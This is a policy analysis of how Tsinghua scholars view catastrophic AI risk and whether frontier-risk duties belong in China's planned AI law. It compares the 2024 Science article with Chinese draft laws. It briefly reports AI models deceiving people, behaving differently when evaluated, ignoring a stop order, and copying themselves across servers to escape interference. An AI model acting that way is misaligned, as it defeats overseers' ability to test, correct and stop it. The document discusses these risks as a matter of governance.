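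He again mentioned a pause here, writing that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, feared losing control of frontier models and had called on leading companies to "pause". Xue used this as evidence that concern was rising and, as in July, gave no opinion on a pause. Elsewhere in the essay he observed that most economies retreat when regulation conflicts with industrial competitiveness. He was criticising the European Union's delay of its AI rules, but the remark is also a fair challenge to his own hope that China can have both.

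### How urgent do his colleagues think the danger is?

Yao is the most openly worried of the Tsinghua group. In June 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks, according to the MIRI collection. At WAIC the following month he said that artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities, was arriving faster than expected and might be hard to control. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports his reasoning that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. Even so, he thought people everywhere could live better if governments managed safety well.

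Zhang has signed many of the same warnings. He signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He and Yao also signed the 2025 superintelligence statement, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. That statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, along with strong public support, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

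That is a much clearer position on slowing development than anything in Xue's speeches. Xue may share it, since Zeng told the Sanders meeting that Xue had supported the superintelligence statement too. But Xue did not mention it in his own answers, and a colleague's passing remark is weak evidence.

Members of the group also differ on which danger is most pressing. Xue puts loss of control first. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that Yao and Zhang signed the London statement, which treats misuse as most urgent. The statement predicted that within a year, groups or individuals with few resources would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that previously only states could. It expected biological misuse to follow and included loss of control among the broader risks ahead. The two rankings are compatible, since the worst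 danger need not be the nearest, but they could lead to different priorities, such as protecting hospitals and power grids now or limiting self-improving systems before they exist.

MIRI quotes Xiao Qian as arguing in April 2025 that China and the United States should rebuild trust to "address the existential risks of AI". Publications from her center, Tsinghua CISS, vary in tone. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* describes talks on loss of control, cyberattacks and biology, and says some risks are too large for any country to handle alone. A more sceptical CISS essay treats "existential risks" as an American framing that presents Silicon Valley companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it.

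Liang Zheng's position is the hardest to determine. His remark to CGTN about red lines concerned risks to the industry's development, and he is not on IDAIS's list of signatories. He works mainly on domestic regulation, so neither fact is much evidence of whether he disagrees with the others.

### Do they stress danger abroad and growth at home?

Many of the Tsinghua scholars' strongest warnings about catastrophe are joint statements with Western scientists, while Xue's digital economy speech, given at a Tsinghua conference, does not mention catastrophe. A reader might suspect that the scholars talk about catastrophe to reassure foreigners and about growth to please Beijing.

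Xue's other texts do not fit this pattern. In the Communist Party's own newspaper, he called loss of control the most concerning risk, and he was blunter there than on Capitol Hill. The October essay, which listed weapons and runaway systems, was also for Chinese readers. He had raised such risks at home before Xi's speech in July 2026. At a conference on China's digital economy in April 2024, he asked whether artificial general intelligence could become uncontrollable and threaten the survival of human society, according to Geopolitechs (2024). In the same speech, he worried that China was falling behind the United States in large language models. Since domestic audiences have heard both concerns from him, he probably left these risks out of his 2026 speech more because of its subject than because of its audience.

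He does talk about the two governments differently to different audiences. In Washington he blamed "the geopolitical situation" for the lack of cooperation and admitted faults in China's system. In *People's Daily* he said that no other country was as proactive as China in guiding AI, and that there was little reason to expect more from the United States at present. In another interview with the paper, translated in *Three of China's Leading Scholars Discuss the Future of Global AI Governance* (Tracking People's Daily), he criticised countries that try to monopolise technology through blockades. He also said that governments still disagreed about which red lines to draw, but did not mention the ones he had signed in Beijing.

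Zhang fits the suspicion better. In an interview with a Chinese business channel, which the World Internet Conference (2026) reported in March, he predicted that people might work only two days a week in about ten years, with no loss of pay, and that robots could outnumber humans. The following month in London, he signed a warning that some damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks was now likely. But his institute then published that warning in Chinese, under a headline that named him and Yao.

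## Do they want frontier risk written into Chinese law?

Three of the Tsinghua scholars, Xue, Yao and Zhang Yaqin, co-wrote a May 2024 article in *Science* that urges governments to be ready to license the most capable AI models and halt their development. The article addresses governments in general and makes no request about China's bill. In the interviews, speeches and essays cited here, neither Xue nor Liang Zheng asks for a clause on frontier risk or loss of control in the comprehensive AI law. They may have done so elsewhere, or in private advice to the government.

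### The 2024 *Science* article

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* has 25 authors, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. A week after it appeared, Tsinghua's public policy school (清华大学公共管理学院) reprinted the text with a Chinese translation from I-AIIG in *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章《人工智能飞速进步背景下的极端风险管理》* (2024).

The authors argue that existing plans for governing AI "fall critically short". They want regulators to protect whistleblowers and to monitor both model development and the use of supercomputers. Developers of frontier models would have to:

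- report incidents
- register key information about their models and datasets
- give outside auditors deep access to a model from the start of its development
- show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits
- accept legal liability for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented

For exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could evade human control, governments should also be ready to restrict what the systems may do in important social roles. Governments should be able to require security for them that is strong enough to stop hackers working for a foreign state.

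The duty to show that risks are acceptable would change the regulator's position most, because the regulator would no longer have to prove that a model is dangerous before acting. Instead, the developer would submit a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence, as companies already do in aviation and medical devices.

The authors also propose "policies that automatically trigger when AI hits certain capability milestones". A government would decide in advance which capabilities trigger which duties. For example, a rule might require a developer to get permission for further training once its model can copy itself to another computer without help. Strict duties would take effect without new legislation if AI advanced quickly, and the requirements would relax if progress slowed. People who disagree about how fast AI will develop could therefore accept the same rule, since a sceptic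 would not expect it to take effect.

The weak point is that dangerous capabilities are hard to measure. The article concedes that tests can sometimes reveal such a capability but cannot reliably rule one out, and that advanced systems might behave differently during evaluation. Regulators would therefore have to set each milestone well short of the real danger, and developers would probably object to bearing compliance costs for harmless models.

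The article is limited evidence of what Xue wants for China, because he signed it with 24 others and may not want every item in it written into Chinese law. It mentions China only as one of several governments that have taken useful first steps. It also warns against "quickly outdated, inflexible laws", which is close to Xue's own complaint about slow regulation, and leaves open which powers belong in a statute.

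Even so, China would have to change its rules considerably to follow the article. The 2023 measures on generative AI exempt research and in-house use. The article criticises rules that leave out systems still in development, because a model can be dangerous before the public can use it. Someone could steal it, for instance, or its developer could give it too much freedom inside the company.

I-AIIG's translation is milder than the original in places. The English text calls for governments to be ready to "license" the most capable systems, while the Chinese text calls for them to "manage" (管理) the systems' development. The translation also omits whistleblower protection, incident reporting and the remark about inflexible laws. It keeps the power to suspend development and the warning of human extinction, so loose translation is a more likely explanation than an attempt to hide the authors'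 demands. But an official who read only the Chinese would not learn that Xue had put his name to a call for licensing.

### Xue and Liang on lawmaking

Xue told *People's Daily* that lawmaking lags behind technology because it must be careful. In Pekingnology's translation, he presents this lag as a problem, saying there is "a constant concern" that governance may not keep up. He also said that "advance preparation is essential" because past experience is a poor guide to new problems, and that society cannot let AI companies decide where it is heading.

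These remarks support acting before a disaster, but Xue did not say whether a government should prepare with a statute, a technical standard or an emergency plan.

Liang went further towards supporting compulsory limits in his early 2024 interview with CGTN. He said large models are a "black box" that "may act against human beings", and called this an "uncontrollable risk". He compared the problem to telling a monkey what to do. Since people cannot reason with a monkey, he said, they can only put it in a zoo or "make some restrictions compulsorily".

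Compulsory restrictions go further than the voluntary commitments China mainly relies on for frontier risk. But a ministry can also issue compulsory rules, and Liang did not discuss when China should pass a general AI law or what form it should take. He then compared AI with nuclear arms control, so he may have been thinking about international agreements as much as domestic law.

I-AIIG and Alibaba are more cautious in their draft paper. They expect China's governance framework to keep changing as models gain abilities and companies find new uses for them. If they are right, a statute full of technical detail would be a poor fit.

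### Can agile governance deal with harm that cannot be undone?

Agile governance relies on correcting mistakes. The 2023 demand that chatbots be perfectly accurate was a mistake that regulators could easily see and correct.

Loss of control might be neither. The *Science* article describes how an AI system with harmful goals could win people's trust, acquire resources and copy itself across servers around the world to avoid interference. Regulators might learn from such an event that their rules were too weak, but have no chance to strengthen them. The rules for this danger have to be good enough before the first serious failure, but Xue argues for agility because regulators rarely understand a new technology that early.

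One reply is that regulators can learn from small failures. If an AI agent ignores an order to stop during a laboratory test, regulators get a warning without a catastrophe. Xue's idea of partnership would help here, because developers see such failures first. But developers must report what they see, even when it embarrasses them, and the warnings must come early enough. The *Science* paper casts doubt on whether they will come early enough, since it says that unforeseen capabilities often come to light only after deployment.

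Automatic triggers offer a better reply because the government agrees on the strict rule now, but companies face its full requirements only if the danger approaches. This would also ease a tension between two texts from Xue's circle in 2024. The *Science* article holds that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation", while the paper with Alibaba warns against premature regulation. A dormant rule is a way to prepare that places little burden on most companies, though someone has to keep testing frontier models to know whether they have reached the milestone.

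Xue has not given this reply himself. But he has said that a cycle of AI improving itself "must be avoided", which suggests that he accepts the reply's premise, at least for that danger, that regulators should not wait to see what happens.

### Would a short statute solve the problem?

A short statute could combine a firm legal duty with rules that change quickly. It would contain three lasting obligations:

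1. Developers of frontier models must test them for specified dangers, during development as well as before release.
2. They must report dangerous results and serious incidents to a named regulator.
3. The regulator may restrict a model or stop work on it when the results cross a set limit.

The statute would leave the tests, the limits and the definition of a frontier model to regulations and technical standards. Officials could then replace an outdated test within months without changing the duty to test.

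This design is an inference from the Tsinghua scholars' views. It combines the powers described in the *Science* article with Xue's preference for limited rules and frequent revision, but neither Xue nor Liang proposes it in the texts cited here. Caixin reported that the planning commission promised a "foundational" law. Such a law could include this design, but the promise does not show that officials are considering it.

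Two legal scholars outside Xue's circle have suggested something similar in form, though neither presents it as an answer to loss of control. In *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024), Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law recommends a law in the style of "general provisions", which the state would refine step by step. Dai Xin, a deputy dean of Peking University's law school, told *Legal Daily* that the law should concentrate on a top-level framework, including who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. Dai wants the law to be both stable and flexible.

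Putting the duties in a statute gives them more authority, because a ministry can weaken its own rule when industry complains but cannot repeal a law. The risk is that the statute specifies very little. If regulators set the limit too high or choose an easy test, a company can obey the law while building a dangerous model.

If the statute required only "safety testing", regulators might keep testing mainly for politically sensitive content. To reduce frontier risk, even a short law would have to name the dangers it covers.

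### The legislature and other experts

Zhou Guangquan is dean of Tsinghua's law school and a vice-chair of the National People's Congress committee that deals with constitutional and legal matters. In spring 2025 he told a forum in Beijing that the legislature saw a need to regulate AI but no urgent need for a comprehensive law, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach* (2025). He also indicated reluctance to borrow the European Union's risk-based approach.

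Zhou was describing the legislature's position, so his remarks are poor evidence of what Tsinghua scholars want. His remarks also predate the 2026 work plans, which included a promise to speed up the law. His reluctance about the European model is compatible with rules on frontier risk, because a country can regulate a few very capable models without sorting every AI product into a risk class.

Zhi Zhenfeng, the legal scholar who wants separate rules first, told *Legal Daily* that before passing a general law, lawmakers would need to understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how the current rules work in practice. Frontier models may keep changing faster than lawmakers can study them, so requirements that are sensible for a law on ordinary products could postpone a law on these models indefinitely.

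His priorities for the next three to five years are the supply of data and computing power, stronger legal standing for existing safeguards, clearer liability and China's part in global governance. Catastrophic risk is not among them. But he wants to strengthen the legal standing of existing safeguards by moving algorithm filing and security assessments from ministry rules to a higher level of law. If lawmakers did that, they could also add tests for dangerous capabilities to a system that developers already know.

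Another route is to amend existing laws. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a newsletter analysis of the legislature's annual session in March, judged that a comprehensive AI law did not look imminent and that lawmakers were more likely to add more AI provisions to existing statutes. They had already added one to the Cybersecurity Law. The analysis also found that the new Five-Year Plan calls for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but gives only data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches as examples of the risks.

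Some people at the session were more specific. Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with "superhuman" capabilities could escape human control. Zong Qiang of China Telecom described malicious code written by AI and fraud using cloned voices, and proposed dedicated legislation. People can therefore raise loss of control in Chinese politics, so Xue's silence about a clause is unlikely to mean that the topic is forbidden.

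Legal scholars mostly want an AI law. By 2024, the mainstream academic view was that legislation should be sped up, though scholars still disagreed about its aims and contents, according to the editor's note to *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium in a Beihang University journal. In October 2026, 钟 reported an early consensus against both a single law covering everything and leaving the technology alone. The article described a move from responding to problems to setting rules in advance, which is the direction frontier risk requires.

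### The 2024 scholars' draft

In March 2024, seven experts from Chinese universities and a government-linked research academy circulated a full draft law, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated. Zhang Linghan was one of the drafters, and none of them came from Tsinghua.

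The draft covers frontier models without using the term. Its "critical AI" category includes foundation models, the large general models on which companies build other products, once they reach thresholds for computing power, size and use that regulators would set later. Developers of critical AI would need a security department, a named person in charge and an emergency plan.

The draft's demands overlap with those of the *Science* article but are weaker on most points:

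| Subject | *Science* article | 2024 scholars' draft |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of safety | Developers must show that risks are acceptable | Developers assess risks at least once a year and report to regulators |
| Outside checks | Auditors have deep access from the start of development | Regulators carry out random inspections and tests, and commission audits when necessary |
| Licences | Governments prepare to license exceptionally capable systems | Developers need a licence only where another law or regulation requires one |
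| Power to stop | Governments can halt development because of a worrying capability | Developers may interrupt operation in an emergency; regulators may suspend a business for serious violations |
| Research | Rules should cover systems still in development | Scientific research is exempt |

The difference in regulators' power to stop a company matters most for loss of control. Under the draft, regulators could suspend a company that broke the law, but they would have no clear power to stop one that followed every rule and still produced a model with alarming abilities.

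No article deals directly with loss of control, but Article 77, on general-purpose AI, comes closest. It requires developers to ensure safety through "value alignment" (training a model to act in line with human values), to assess safety regularly according to the system's risks and capabilities, and to report the results. The draft defines general-purpose AI broadly enough to include many of today's chatbots, so these duties would apply well before anyone built a system that could escape control.

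Article 95 could undo much of this. It exempts free and open-source AI from the whole law, and the Chinese premier describes the country's models as leaders of the global open-source ecosystem. Depending on how regulators read the exemption, a developer might avoid the testing duties by releasing its model as free and open source.

### The Zhejiang University drafts

Zhejiang University released a newer draft on 24 September 2026, with 99 articles. It classifies AI by how well a system suits its task. As 红星新闻 (2026), in *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布*, reported, regulators would make three judgements:

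- how far the system can act by itself, on a scale of four grades from assistance to autonomous execution
- how reliable and controllable it is, also in four grades
- how much harm the task could cause, in three grades

Several of the criteria relate to loss of control. The second judgement covers whether people can take over and whether the system stays within set limits, and the third covers whether the result can be reversed. Developers would have to repeat the assessment when the system or its task changed, which resembles agile governance. The article mentions no separate clause on frontier models or loss of control.

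The theory behind the draft also fits frontier risk poorly. Sun Xiaoxia, who leads the university's institute for digital law, said that risk comes from a mismatch between a system and its task, not from how powerful the system is. That explains the risk from a diagnostic program that receives cases too difficult for it, but it works less well for a model that could help design a pathogen. The model's capability is itself the reason for concern, because a user can turn it to a task that no regulator approved.

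*中國人工智能立法* (2026), a June essay in a Hong Kong journal, sets out the same theory. It mentions the fear that AI could come to dominate people, but treats this as a more distant worry and warns against letting "risk anxiety" guide regulation. The draft also responded to business complaints. Scholars told Caixin that it addressed duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch and the burden on smaller companies.

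A second version followed on 7 November. According to 杨 (2026), in *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版*, it adds detail on AI agents, including their authority to act for a user, their access to other companies' platforms and liability for their mistakes. One of its questions is whether a user must pay when an agent orders the wrong meal. Clear limits on an agent's authority could help people keep control of more capable systems, but the examples concern mistakes in everyday transactions that a refund or a court can put right.
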